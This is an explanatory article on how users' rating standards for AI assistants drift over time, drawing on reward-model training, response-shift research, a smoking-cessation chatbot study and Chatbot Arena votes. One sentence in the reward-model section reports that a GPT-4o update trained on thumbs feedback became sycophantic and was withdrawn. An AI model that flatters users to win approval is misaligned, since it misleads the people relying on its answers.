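# How AI models change what their users expect and how they rate answers

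## How an answer gets rated and how the standard behind a rating can move

People judge AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Meta AI when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick one of two answers shown side by side, or switch to another product. Developers use these judgments to decide which version to release and to train later versions. But a rating depends on the person as well as the answer. Each person has a *rating standard*, the level of quality or mix of qualities they require before calling an answer good, and that standard may change with the answers they have already seen. *Standard drift* is a change in the rating standard over time, so that the same answer to the same prompt would get a different rating.

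Health and well-being researchers have studied this kind of change for decades, often in patients who report on their own pain or quality of life. There is much less evidence on AI assistants. One reason, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, is that most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment, from systems that were changing, or from people who knew which system they were using.

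### Thumbs, scores and side-by-side votes

An *absolute rating* judges an answer by itself, such as a thumbs-down or a score of 5 out of 7. A *relative rating* is a choice between two or more answers seen together. Companies may collect both. When OpenAI tests a new model on a small number of ChatGPT users, it looks at thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models, mixes the two kinds of rating on one screen. Visitors can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote is an absolute rating because the visitor judges both answers against a standard they have in mind.

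Most answers get no rating. Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a message by holding a finger on it, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages had one. The hearts clustered in emotional conversation with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them to end a conversation warmly. An average of such ratings therefore reflects a small and fairly unusual sample of what people do with an assistant.

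Scores for individual answers can also conflict with side-by-side choices between them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score single answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, choose between the same answers in pairs. Rankings based on the scores conflicted with the side-by-side choices in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure includes pairs that got equal scores but had a clear winner side by side. Annotators also did not agree especially well with one another. A fourth annotator matched the verdict of three others on 62.7% of pairs, with half credit for some ties. But noise may not explain all of the conflicts. In one comparison that the researchers examined, annotators gave the denser answer a higher score but preferred the more accurate one side by side.

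Absolute and relative ratings have different weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models used as judges, notes that absolute scores can hide small differences, while relative ratings are more open to bias from the order and length of the answers and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Relative ratings are attractive for studying drift because the rater sees both answers and doesn't have to remember a standard. Chen and colleagues expect relative ratings to be more stable than absolute ones, following a line of psychology that goes back to L. L. Thurstone's work in 1927.

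### From ratings to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned an existing language model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a new answer. It gives each answer a single number, and the difference between two numbers is the predicted log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. If one answer scores a point higher than another, contractors should prefer it about 73% of the time. In the last step, the assistant wrote new answers, the reward model scored them in place of the contractors,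 and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

A reward model trained on relative ratings learns only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of example answers the contractors had written. If the contractors had become stricter about every answer but ranked them the same way, the reward model would have been the same.

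Absolute ratings reflect how readily users give approval. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, each marked as having received a heart or not, to predict the probability of a heart. If users began giving hearts less often, a model trained on the newer data would predict a lower probability for the same answer. The team then trained versions of the assistant on this prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. OpenAI also used thumbs data in training, adding it as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

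### Why an average rating changes

Suppose the share of thumbs-down among an assistant's ratings rises from 10% to 15% over a year. The model may have changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, all under the same product name. Even a version that a company says is fixed can run with new standing instructions from the operator or a shorter maximum answer length. The prompts may also have changed, since people may bring harder problems as they learn what an assistant can do.

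Ratings may also change because different people are rating. Research on online reviews, summarised by Chen and colleagues, has found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones. Suppose enthusiasts reject 10% of answers and sceptics reject 30%. An even mix of the two rejects 20%. If sceptics grow to three quarters of the pool, the rejection rate rises to 25%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

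The remaining cause, and the only one that counts as standard drift, is that each rater has come to apply a different standard. To isolate it, a researcher has to keep the model, the prompts, the raters and the design of the rating page the same, since the page design alone can shift votes. It helps to follow the same people over time. Chen and colleagues point out that if standards are rising, the same person should become harsher, whereas a change in who is rating would not change how any one person rates. If standards are rising, newcomers should also be strict from their first vote, because they have already used better AI before they arrived. Strict newcomers are weaker evidence, though, because people who arrive late may differ from earlier raters in other ways.

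### Threshold shift and taste shift

Standards can drift in two ways. In a *threshold shift*, people demand more (or less) quality but rank answers as before. In a *taste shift*, people change which qualities they prefer, so they rank answers differently.

Chen and colleagues model the threshold case by assuming that a person perceives an answer as having quality *q* and rejects it if *q* is below a threshold *r*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant's perceived quality is normally distributed across answers, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. With *r* at 50, one standard deviation below the mean, people reject 16% of answers. If *r* rises to 55, they reject 31%. Rejections nearly double even though the answers and their ranking by quality stay the same.

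A person comparing two answers votes "both are bad" only when the better one falls below their threshold. If the two answers' qualities vary independently, that happens 2.5% of the time with the threshold at 50 and 9.5% of the time at 55. Real answers to a hard prompt tend to fail together, which would raise both figures. Raising the threshold can also change the win rate, even if the ordering of answers stays the same, because it removes some comparisons from the count of clear wins. The stronger model's share of the remaining wins stays constant only if the removed comparisons would have split in the same proportion.

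The *q* in this model is quality as the rater perceives it, so closer reading can have the same effect as a higher threshold. Suppose people keep the threshold at 50 but read more closely, notice more flaws, and see every answer as five points worse. They will reject 31% of answers, just as they would if they had raised the threshold to 55. Chen and colleagues call people pickier in either case, and suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two apart. If raters began to catch planted errors they used to miss, closer reading would be the more likely explanation. Closer reading may also lower the rating of a fluent but mistaken answer more than that of a plain and correct one, in which case the order of answers changes too.

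A taste shift can occur only when answers are judged on more than one quality. Suppose answer A scores 80 for accuracy and 40 for presentation, and answer B scores 60 and 70. A person who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and presentation 0.3 values A at 68 and B at 63. If the same person comes to weigh the two equally, A falls to 60 and B rises to 65, so the person now prefers B. Relative ratings reflect this change, and a reward model trained on them would learn it.

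Health researchers draw much the same line under the name *response shift*. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, recount an influential scheme in which one component is recalibration, a change in a person's internal yardstick. Their example is a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, suffers the far worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Another component is reprioritization, as when friendships come to matter more for someone's quality of life, and physical function less, after a disabling car crash. Recalibration resembles a threshold shift, reprioritization a taste shift. (The scheme also includes a change in what the person takes the question to be about.)

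These effects are common in medicine but modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies. Of these, 130 detected some response shift, but only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested showed one. Median recalibration effects were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, while median effects for changed priorities or concepts rarely exceeded 0.15. Rating your own health after illness is very different from rating a chatbot's answers, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But the review gives some reason to expect that changes in the standard users rate against will be easier to detect than changes in what they value.

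The standard behind a rating can move even when satisfaction does not change. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* describes a person whose real satisfaction stays at 7 but who reports 4 out of 10 in one survey and 6 in the next, because the numbers have come to mean something different. In ratings of AI answers, this would count as a threshold shift, which is separate from whether users had become less happy with the answers.

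### Where the reference point comes from

In the best-known account of a moving standard, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against an *adaptation level*, a reference point formed from past experience. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, an article on how people judge a series of payments, expresses the judgment as a constant times the difference between the stimulus and the reference point, which depends on the average of the stimuli the person has encountered. Expectation-disconfirmation theory, from consumer research, similarly holds that satisfaction depends on how performance compares with what the person expected.

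As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a user's reference point *s* moves a fraction *a* of the way toward the quality *q* they experience in each period, and their satisfaction is the gap *q* − *s*. If quality grows by *g* each period, growth adds *g* to the gap while adaptation removes *a* times the gap, so the gap settles at *g*/*a*, where the two balance. With *g* = 2 and *a* = 0.25, it settles at 8, even as the assistant keeps improving. Once improvement stops, the gap shrinks by a quarter each period, from 8 to 6 to 4.5 and on toward zero, so the user's satisfaction falls even though the assistant is as good as it has ever been.

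An assistant that doesn't change while others improve does worse. If the user's experience comes mainly from the improving assistants, the reference keeps rising by 2 each period, and satisfaction with the unchanged assistant goes from 8 to 6, 4, 2, 0 and then turns negative. Satisfaction therefore depends on whether people form their reference from one product or from the whole category.

*Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* points to evidence that people adapt faster to better conditions than to worse ones, so a single value of *a* for both directions is too simple. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* notes that people adapt at different rates and sometimes not fully, with lasting changes in well-being after unemployment and marriage. The gap's decay to zero therefore follows from the arithmetic and doesn't always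 happen in people.

Standards may also move because bad answers become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became scarce, participants began to call purplish dots blue. By analogy, a user who seldom meets a serious error might start to count a clumsy sentence as a bad answer. But the direction of the shift is uncertain. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity more typically makes observers less willing to report the rare thing, and feedback on each judgment can affect which way their judgments shift.

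Past experience also affects how people rate answers in two other ways. Users who anchor on an earlier version judge a new release by comparing it with the one it replaced, so a loss they notice can outweigh gains that a newcomer would see. The *mere exposure effect* is the tendency to like something more after encountering it before. It could make users like a familiar style of answer more, even as they adapt to a level of quality and become less impressed by it.

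## A smoking-cessation chatbot rated before and after ChatGPT's release

If people judge an assistant against the best one they have used, a new product can lower the ratings of an older one that has not changed. Researchers in Toronto looked for this effect in MIBot, a chatbot meant to help smokers decide to quit. They tested it on 143 smokers in November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Six months later they tested the same version on 129 new participants, who were less satisfied with it. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* that people had come to expect more of chatbots in general.

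That would be a threshold shift, which is plausible. But the study leaves considerable room for other explanations, partly because nobody asked participants beforehand what they expected.

### Expectation, performance and the gap between them

Expectation-disconfirmation theory is the usual explanation for why higher expectations might lower a rating. Richard Oliver developed it in marketing research, most fully in a 1980 paper on customer satisfaction. Disconfirmation is the gap between how well a customer expected a product to perform and how well they think it did, positive if it did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the gap. In 2001 Anol Bhattacherjee applied the theory to software that people have already adopted. In his model, people are more satisfied with software that meets their expectations and find it more useful,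 and both make them more inclined to keep using it.

A simple version of the theory is *S* = *cE* + *d*(*P* − *E*), where *S* is satisfaction, *E* is expectation and *P* is perceived performance. The weight *c* is the direct effect of expectation on satisfaction, and *d* is the effect of the gap between performance and expectation. Rearranging gives *S* = *dP* + (*c* − *d*)*E*, so higher expectations raise satisfaction if *c* is larger than *d* and lower it if *c* is smaller. Suppose performance is 7 and expectations rise from 5 to 8. With *c* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.6, satisfaction falls from 2.2 to 1.0. With the weights swapped, it rises from 3.4 to 4.6.

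*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes two rival predictions from psychology about how expectations affect ratings. Under *contrast*, people react to the difference between what they expected and what they got, so high expectations lead to lower ratings. Under *assimilation*, people tend to see what they expected to see, so high expectations lead to higher ratings. The usual explanation of the MIBot result works only if contrast is the stronger effect.

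Researchers often add that falling short of expectations lowers satisfaction more than exceeding them by the same amount raises it. Suppose each point of surplus adds 0.3 to satisfaction and each point of shortfall subtracts 0.9. If performance is 7, raising expectations from 5 to 6 lowers satisfaction by 0.3, while raising them from 7 to 8 lowers it by 0.9. Higher expectations would then reduce satisfaction only a little for an assistant that impresses people, and much more for one that only just meets their expectations.

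It isn't clear that chatbot users react this unevenly. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.169 with the share of prompts where the chatbot exceeded expectations and −0.143 with the share where it fell short, so the two correlations were nearly the same size. But a correlation also depends on how often each outcome occurs, so these figures can't show whether one bad answer lowers satisfaction more than one good answer raises it.

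### The same chatbot, six months apart

MIBot uses motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people work through their mixed feelings about a habit. It asks scripted questions about what a smoker likes and dislikes about smoking, what they want to change, and what steps that would take. After each answer, a language model writes a short reflection on it, and MIBot asks whether the reflection made sense.

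The script largely rules out a change in prompts between the two tests, because MIBot asked the questions and the conversations followed the same course both times. Participants also wrote about as much as before, averaging 5.0 words per reply in November and 5.4 in May.

Zhu and colleagues recruited both groups through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After the conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire about MIBot's empathy, including how well it had put them at ease. They also described MIBot in three words and wrote what they would change about the conversation. A week later they again rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were about quitting, how important it was to them and how ready they felt.

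| Measure | November 2022 | May 2023 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.66 | .001 |
| Rated empathy (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.72 | .01 |
| Positivity of the three words (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.76 | .15 |
| Change in confidence about quitting | +0.86 | +0.60 | .29 |
| Change in importance of quitting | +0.69 | +0.40 | .21 |
| Change in readiness to quit | +0.35 | +0.33 | .95 |

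P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups came from the same population. Satisfaction and rated empathy fell by more than chance would easily explain. The three measures of MIBot's effect on smokers did not change significantly, but that is weak evidence that MIBot worked equally well. The gains in confidence and importance were smaller in May, and individual results varied so much that a real loss of that size could have gone undetected.

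The practical concern that led Zhu and colleagues to repeat the test is valid whatever caused the drop in ratings. If they had released a slightly better version in May and compared its ratings with those from November, the new version might have looked worse than the old one.

### What pulled the satisfaction score down

Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in satisfaction mainly to lower perceived empathy, but their own figures suggest a different main cause. The satisfaction score is the mean of three parts, each running from 0 to 1. The first is the empathy questionnaire, and the second is a software rating of how positive the three words were. The third is based on what people wrote when asked what they would change, scored 0 if they wanted MIBot improved and 1 if they did not.

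The mean of the three parts fell by 0.08, so the parts fell by 0.24 in total. Empathy fell by 0.05 and the word ratings by 0.03, which leaves 0.16, or two thirds of the total, for requests for improvement. This implies that the share of people who asked for an improvement rose from about 34% to about 50%. Because the published means are rounded, these requests could account for anywhere from about half to almost four fifths of the fall, but even the low end is much more than empathy contributed.

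Empathy was the only one of the three parts to show a statistically significant change, but significance depends on how noisy a measure is as well as how much it changed. An average over many questions is much less noisy than a single yes-or-no item, so a small change in empathy can reach significance when a larger change in the yes-or-no item does not. Zhu and colleagues report a P of .06 for requests for improvement.

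The figures for that item are also inconsistent with its definition. Zhu and colleagues define it as either 0 or 1, yet they report means of 0.57 and 0.76 with standard deviations of 1.01 and 1.12. A variable that is always 0 or 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5. It also can't have a mean above 0.5 and a median of 0, which they report for both groups. The figures would make sense if they were counts of how many improvements each person asked for, but Zhu and colleagues do not mention a count. With these means, the formula also gives satisfaction scores of 0.66 and 0.57 instead of 0.74 and 0.66. The 34% and 50% are therefore inferences from the other numbers, and only the raw data could confirm them.

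If requests for improvement account for most of the fall, there is less reason to think that users' standards rose. A person who asks for a change may be as content as one who doesn't. Someone who has used ChatGPT knows that a chatbot can hold an open-ended conversation and may suggest that MIBot do the same, which is less likely to occur to someone who has never seen it. The empathy score measures users' judgment of MIBot more directly, and it fell only slightly, from about 4.1 to 3.9 on the questionnaire's original scale of 1 to 5.

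### How much ChatGPT had to do with it

By May 2023, 64% of the participants had used ChatGPT and only 9% had never heard of it. If using it raised people's standards, the heaviest users should have given the lowest ratings. Zhu and colleagues gave each person in the May group a familiarity score based on how long ago they had started using ChatGPT, how often they used it and how long their sessions lasted. Scores ranged from 0, for people who had not heard of it, to 126.

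People who were more familiar with ChatGPT were slightly less satisfied with MIBot (correlation −0.171), though Zhu and colleagues treat the P value of .05 as not significant. Familiarity would account for about 3% of the variation in how people ranked on satisfaction. Its correlation with rated empathy was weaker still (−0.112, P = .21). Familiar users were more likely to ask for improvements (0.188, P = .03). They also reported a larger increase in how important quitting was to them (0.296, P < .001), so any dissatisfaction with MIBot did not stop them from taking quitting seriously.

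Zhu and colleagues respond that expectations may have risen generally, even among people who had not used ChatGPT. This could be true, since many people had read about it or seen others use it. But a rise that affected everyone equally would not show up in comparisons within the May group, so the only evidence for it would be the difference between November and May that it is supposed to explain. On the other hand, the weak correlation may understate the effect of using ChatGPT. People who started using it within months of its release may already have liked chatbots more than others did, which would partly hide a real rise in their standards.

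The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to AI. The average age was 29 in November and 33 in May. In November, 48% had tried to quit smoking in the week before the conversation, compared with 36% in May. Average readiness to quit was 5.4 in November and 4.8 in May. People who are less ready to quit may enjoy a smoking-cessation chatbot less. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge demographic differences between the groups, but they compared the ratings without adjusting for those differences.

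The researchers could not have randomly assigned people to a world with or without ChatGPT, but they could have invited the November participants back to rate MIBot again. The second conversation might have been less engaging, though, because it would have repeated the same scripted questions.

*ChatGPT's Effect on Chatbot Use*, a summary by the journal's publisher, JMIR Publications, makes the much stronger claim that the study illustrates how each advance in AI irrevocably alters what users expect. The study compared two different groups and did not measure expectations in either, so it cannot support that claim.

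### Experiments that tell people what to expect

In 2020, Khadpe and colleagues randomly gave participants different expectations of the same trip-planning assistant. They told participants that it was modelled on a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", while a control group got no description. Participants then said how usable they expected it to be. Trained human workers actually wrote the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read.

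Low expectations led to better ratings. People who read a description suggesting high competence expected a usability of 3.10 out of 5, while those who read one suggesting low competence expected 2.41. After the conversation, the high-competence group rated usability at 3.58 and the low-competence group at 4.02. The low-competence group was also more willing to keep using the assistant (4.25 against 3.42). A contrast effect would produce this pattern. But the high-competence group was not disappointed on average, since its rating also exceeded its expectation, though by less.

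A follow-up that tested five descriptions, with about 20 people for each, suggests that the effect may come mostly from extreme cases. Willingness to keep using the assistant was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but the four descriptions other than the toddler did not differ significantly from one another. People may find a "toddler" that can book flights charming for reasons that would not apply to an ordinary product with modest advertising.

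The results suggest that expecting an assistant to be competent can count against it, while expecting it to be warm counts in its favour. People who expected a warm assistant were more willing to cooperate with it afterwards (4.23 against 3.85) and spent about four minutes longer with it. However, they did not rate it as significantly warmer after use, so the results only partly support assimilation.

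Other experiments have found that high expectations can raise people's ratings of their own performance. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty to suit them. In one experiment, people who believed that the puzzles were adapting to their mistakes had higher expectations of their performance than the control group, and rated it higher afterwards. People who believed that an AI was reading their stress through a webcam showed no significant difference from the control group. In another experiment, each person tried the puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system, and the belief did raise their ratings of their own performance. These beliefs did not significantly change how many errors people made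 in either experiment.

These participants were rating themselves and couldn't easily tell how much an AI had helped, which may be why their expectations persisted. Users of Khadpe's travel assistant, however, could see how well it answered. Kosch and colleagues also describe an earlier video game experiment that is consistent with this explanation. Favourable reviews led people to rate a game more highly if it lived up to them, and more harshly if it wasn't enjoyable. Ratings may move toward expectations (assimilation) when performance is hard to judge or close to what people expected, and away from them (contrast) when the gap is obvious.

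Descriptions do not always change expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants expected to perform better with AI whatever the researchers had told them about it. Khadpe's control group also had fairly high expectations (2.99), close to those of people who had read about a competent assistant. People bring expectations from elsewhere, and the MIBot explanation depends on this.

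### Overselling and underselling current assistants

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran this kind of experiment with real language models. Each of 162 participants used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page either identified the model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Participants rated the model before and after using it to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

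The descriptions affected people's ratings before they used the model. Those who thought it was stronger than it was rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who thought it was weaker gave it 4.79. (Morabito and colleagues say at one point that people filled in these questionnaires before seeing the introductory page, but then the page could not have affected their answers.) After use, ratings fell in the oversold group and rose in the undersold group. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close, so the oversold group still rated the model somewhat higher.

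This is the opposite of what Khadpe and colleagues found for competence, though it is hard to say how large the remaining effect was. Morabito and colleagues report how much each group's ratings changed, but they report no test of the remaining gap. The groups also used different models. Because the strongest model can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, the oversold group had weaker models on average, which alone could have narrowed the gap. When the researchers adjusted for the model's actual strength, ratings still changed more the further the description was from the truth.

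After each task, participants said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. These answers predicted changes in their overall impression, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for intelligence. The quality of their work did not predict these changes (−0.01 and 0.11). The results support expectation-disconfirmation theory, but perhaps less strongly than they appear to, for two reasons. First, a person who says that a model beat their expectations and then rates it more highly than before may be expressing much the same opinion twice. Morabito and colleagues respond that they took the two measures at different times and on different scales. Second, the measure of quality was noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30), so a real effect of quality could have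 been hard to detect.

Expectations also changed how people worked on the acronym task. Those who thought they had a stronger model sent more, shorter messages and were less likely to build on what the model had written. A model's description can therefore change both the answers people get and how they judge them. This problem is more likely with an ordinary assistant than with MIBot, whose script left people little room to ask for different things.

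Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. This goes beyond their experiment, because their participants had read a model's name and a description of its abilities, while visitors to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard vote before they know which models they are comparing.

Where the descriptions in these experiments had an effect, they changed what people predicted about a particular product. ChatGPT may instead have changed what people require of any chatbot. Someone can correctly predict that a clinic's chatbot will be clumsy and still mark it down because they have used something better. To test this directly, researchers would have to give some people a strong assistant for a few weeks and others none, then have both groups rate the same weaker one. Hiding the models' names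 would not remove such an effect, because people would still remember the better answers they had seen.

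## Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, 2023 to 2024

Chatbot Arena's voters don't see which models wrote the answers they compare, and the site kept some models in use for more than a year. Unlike the MIBot study, its public record therefore includes votes from large numbers of people, some of them returning, on the same models at different dates. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. They found that, for a given pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month.

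A November 2026 preprint by Chen and colleagues gives good evidence that people came to judge the same models more harshly. They attribute this to people getting used to better AI, which is plausible, but nobody recorded what other AI the voters had used.

### A blind vote between two answers

A visitor to Chatbot Arena can continue the conversation with both models before voting, and learns the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, say they asked visitors to compare answers because it is hard to get so many people to grade them by one standard. They also filter out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer, because these could reveal a model's identity.

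Chatbot Arena ranks AI models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength score. As with a reward model, only the differences between scores matter. On the scale used in chess, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning.

Rating code quoted by a participant in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, worth half a win to each model. Chen and colleagues do the same in their ratings. Under this rule, more "both are bad" votes bring two models' scores closer together. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total. Its expected score drops from 60.7% to 58.3%, and its rating lead shrinks from about 75 points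 to 58. Stricter voters could therefore narrow the gaps on a leaderboard without changing the order.

To see how careful visitors were, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Visitors agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. They also expected the site to attract mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try new models, so its voters may not be typical of people who use AI assistants.

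### Comparing each pair of models with itself

A *frozen model* is a version that its developer publishes as unchanging. Chen and colleagues counted 106 on the site, of which 33 were dated versions of commercial models, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 had published weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. They excluded another 23 names, including gemini-pro, because the model behind the name could change. About 70% of the votes compared one frozen model with another, and these votes covered 2,231 different pairings.

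Averaging all the votes would be misleading, because the mix of models kept changing. Suppose visitors reject both answers 10% of the time for a strong pair of models and 30% for a weak pair. If each pair gets half the votes, the overall rate is 20%. A month later, visitors reject each pair 2 percentage points more often, but the strong pair now gets three quarters of the votes. The overall rate falls to 17%, even though visitors have become harsher on both pairs.

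Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression that compares each pair only with itself. Its basic form is *y* = *α* + *βt* + *ε*. For each vote, *y* is 1 if the visitor chose "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, *t* is the number of months since 1 May 2023, and *ε* is the part of the vote that the other terms don't explain. Each pair has its own fixed effect, *α*, which accounts for how often visitors usually reject both of its answers. The monthly change in the rejection rate, *β*, is the same for all pairs and is 2 points in the example above.

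Votes in the same week may also move together, for instance after a news story or a temporary change to the site. Chen and colleagues allowed for this in their margin of error. Otherwise, the result would have looked more than twice as precise.

### More rejections, but mostly the same winners

The main estimate of *β* is 1.71 points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Across the whole period, 17.1% of votes on frozen pairs were "both are bad". Votes from 2024 make up 92% of the total, and the estimate for that year alone is 1.91 points a month.

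The rise is also visible without a regression. Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Rejections rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The fourteen included some of the strongest pairs of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, and pairs of small open models. Some pairs share a model, so they are not fourteen independent tests, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all of them.

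The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. The typical vote was on a pair of models that visitors judged over only about two months, so the long trend comes from linking many short, overlapping comparisons. For pairs judged over at least six months, mostly open models from 2023, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

Chen and colleagues also estimated each month separately, without assuming a straight line. Visitors were 17.8 points more likely to reject the same pair in August 2024 than in May 2023, an average rise of 1.2 points a month, or about 14 a year. Their straight-line estimate is higher, at about 21 points a year, partly because most of the votes came in 2024, when the rise was faster.

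As rejections increased, visitors picked a winner less often, while the share of ties hardly changed. When they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That share had no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13), even as rejections rose by about 14 points. A threshold shift should produce this pattern.

The stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level. From December onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Visitors may have become worse at telling answers apart, or may have asked questions on which the stronger model had less of an advantage. The drop could also be noise, because there were few votes and few models in those months. The evidence that visitors kept the same ranking is therefore much stronger for 2024 than for the whole period.

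Even in 2024, a change in visitors' tastes might not show up in the overall share. If visitors came to prefer shorter answers, some of the stronger models would gain votes and others would lose them, and the gains and losses might cancel out.

A steady share also doesn't mean that the leaderboard is robust. Tamara Broderick of MIT and her colleagues found that removing two votes out of tens of thousands changed which model ranked first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, the leading model had lost to a much weaker one.

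### Returning voters and newcomers

To check whether the rise came only from a change in who was voting, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. These were 6% of all identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. Within the same identifier, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month (standard error 0.13).

That estimate still assumes that a voter's general strictness applies equally to every pair. A tighter comparison uses only votes cast under the same identifier on the same pair, more than a month apart. It gives a rise of 2.30 points a month, but from just 11,642 votes, so its standard error is much larger (0.68).

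Newcomers also became stricter. Chen and colleagues looked at the first recorded vote from each identifier and found that, for the same pair of models, the rate of rejecting both answers rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than one in May 2023. If these voters really were new, using Chatbot Arena can't have made them stricter, but later arrivals may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

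The identifiers come from internet addresses, so they do not always correspond to individual people. A university network may have many users, and one person may vote from several addresses. Some apparent newcomers were probably experienced voters on a new connection. Experienced voters were harsher, and in the same month, votes that followed at least ten earlier ones were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections. But even if every newcomer in August 2024 had been that experienced, a gap of this size would explain less than a quarter of the 11.6-point rise.

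Shared addresses could also distort the comparison of returning voters. If stricter people joined an office or university network over time, the votes recorded under its identifier would become harsher even if no individual voter did. The address data cannot rule this out, but it would have to happen on a great many networks to produce the whole trend, and many home connections have only a few users.

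### Better models and a similar rejection rate

Meanwhile, the average strength score of the models in each month's votes rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024. A model picked at random from the later votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier votes. About 80% of model appearances in August 2024 were by models stronger than any on the site in May 2023.

Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often as before, in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Since rejections of the same pair rose by 17.8 points, better models must have offset about 16.6 points of that rise. This estimate is rough because the platform-wide figures include models that were not frozen. Chen and colleagues liken this to a hedonic treadmill, the idea that people soon get used to improvements and end up about as satisfied as before.

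The overall rejection rate was similar at the start and the end partly because of when the data stopped. The monthly rate ranged from 13.8% to 20.6% and was highest in August 2024, which has only two weeks of data, one of them with an unexplained jump in rejections. If the data had stopped earlier, the overall rate would have ended lower than it started. Visitors still became much harsher on the same pairs, but their standards did not necessarily rise as fast as the models improved.

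### Using other models to correct for the drift

Chen and colleagues tested whether a developer could use votes on other models to avoid mistaking a steady rise in rejections of its frozen model for a fault in the model. For each frozen model, they estimated how much rejections had changed in each month on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the rejection rate on the model's own pairs.

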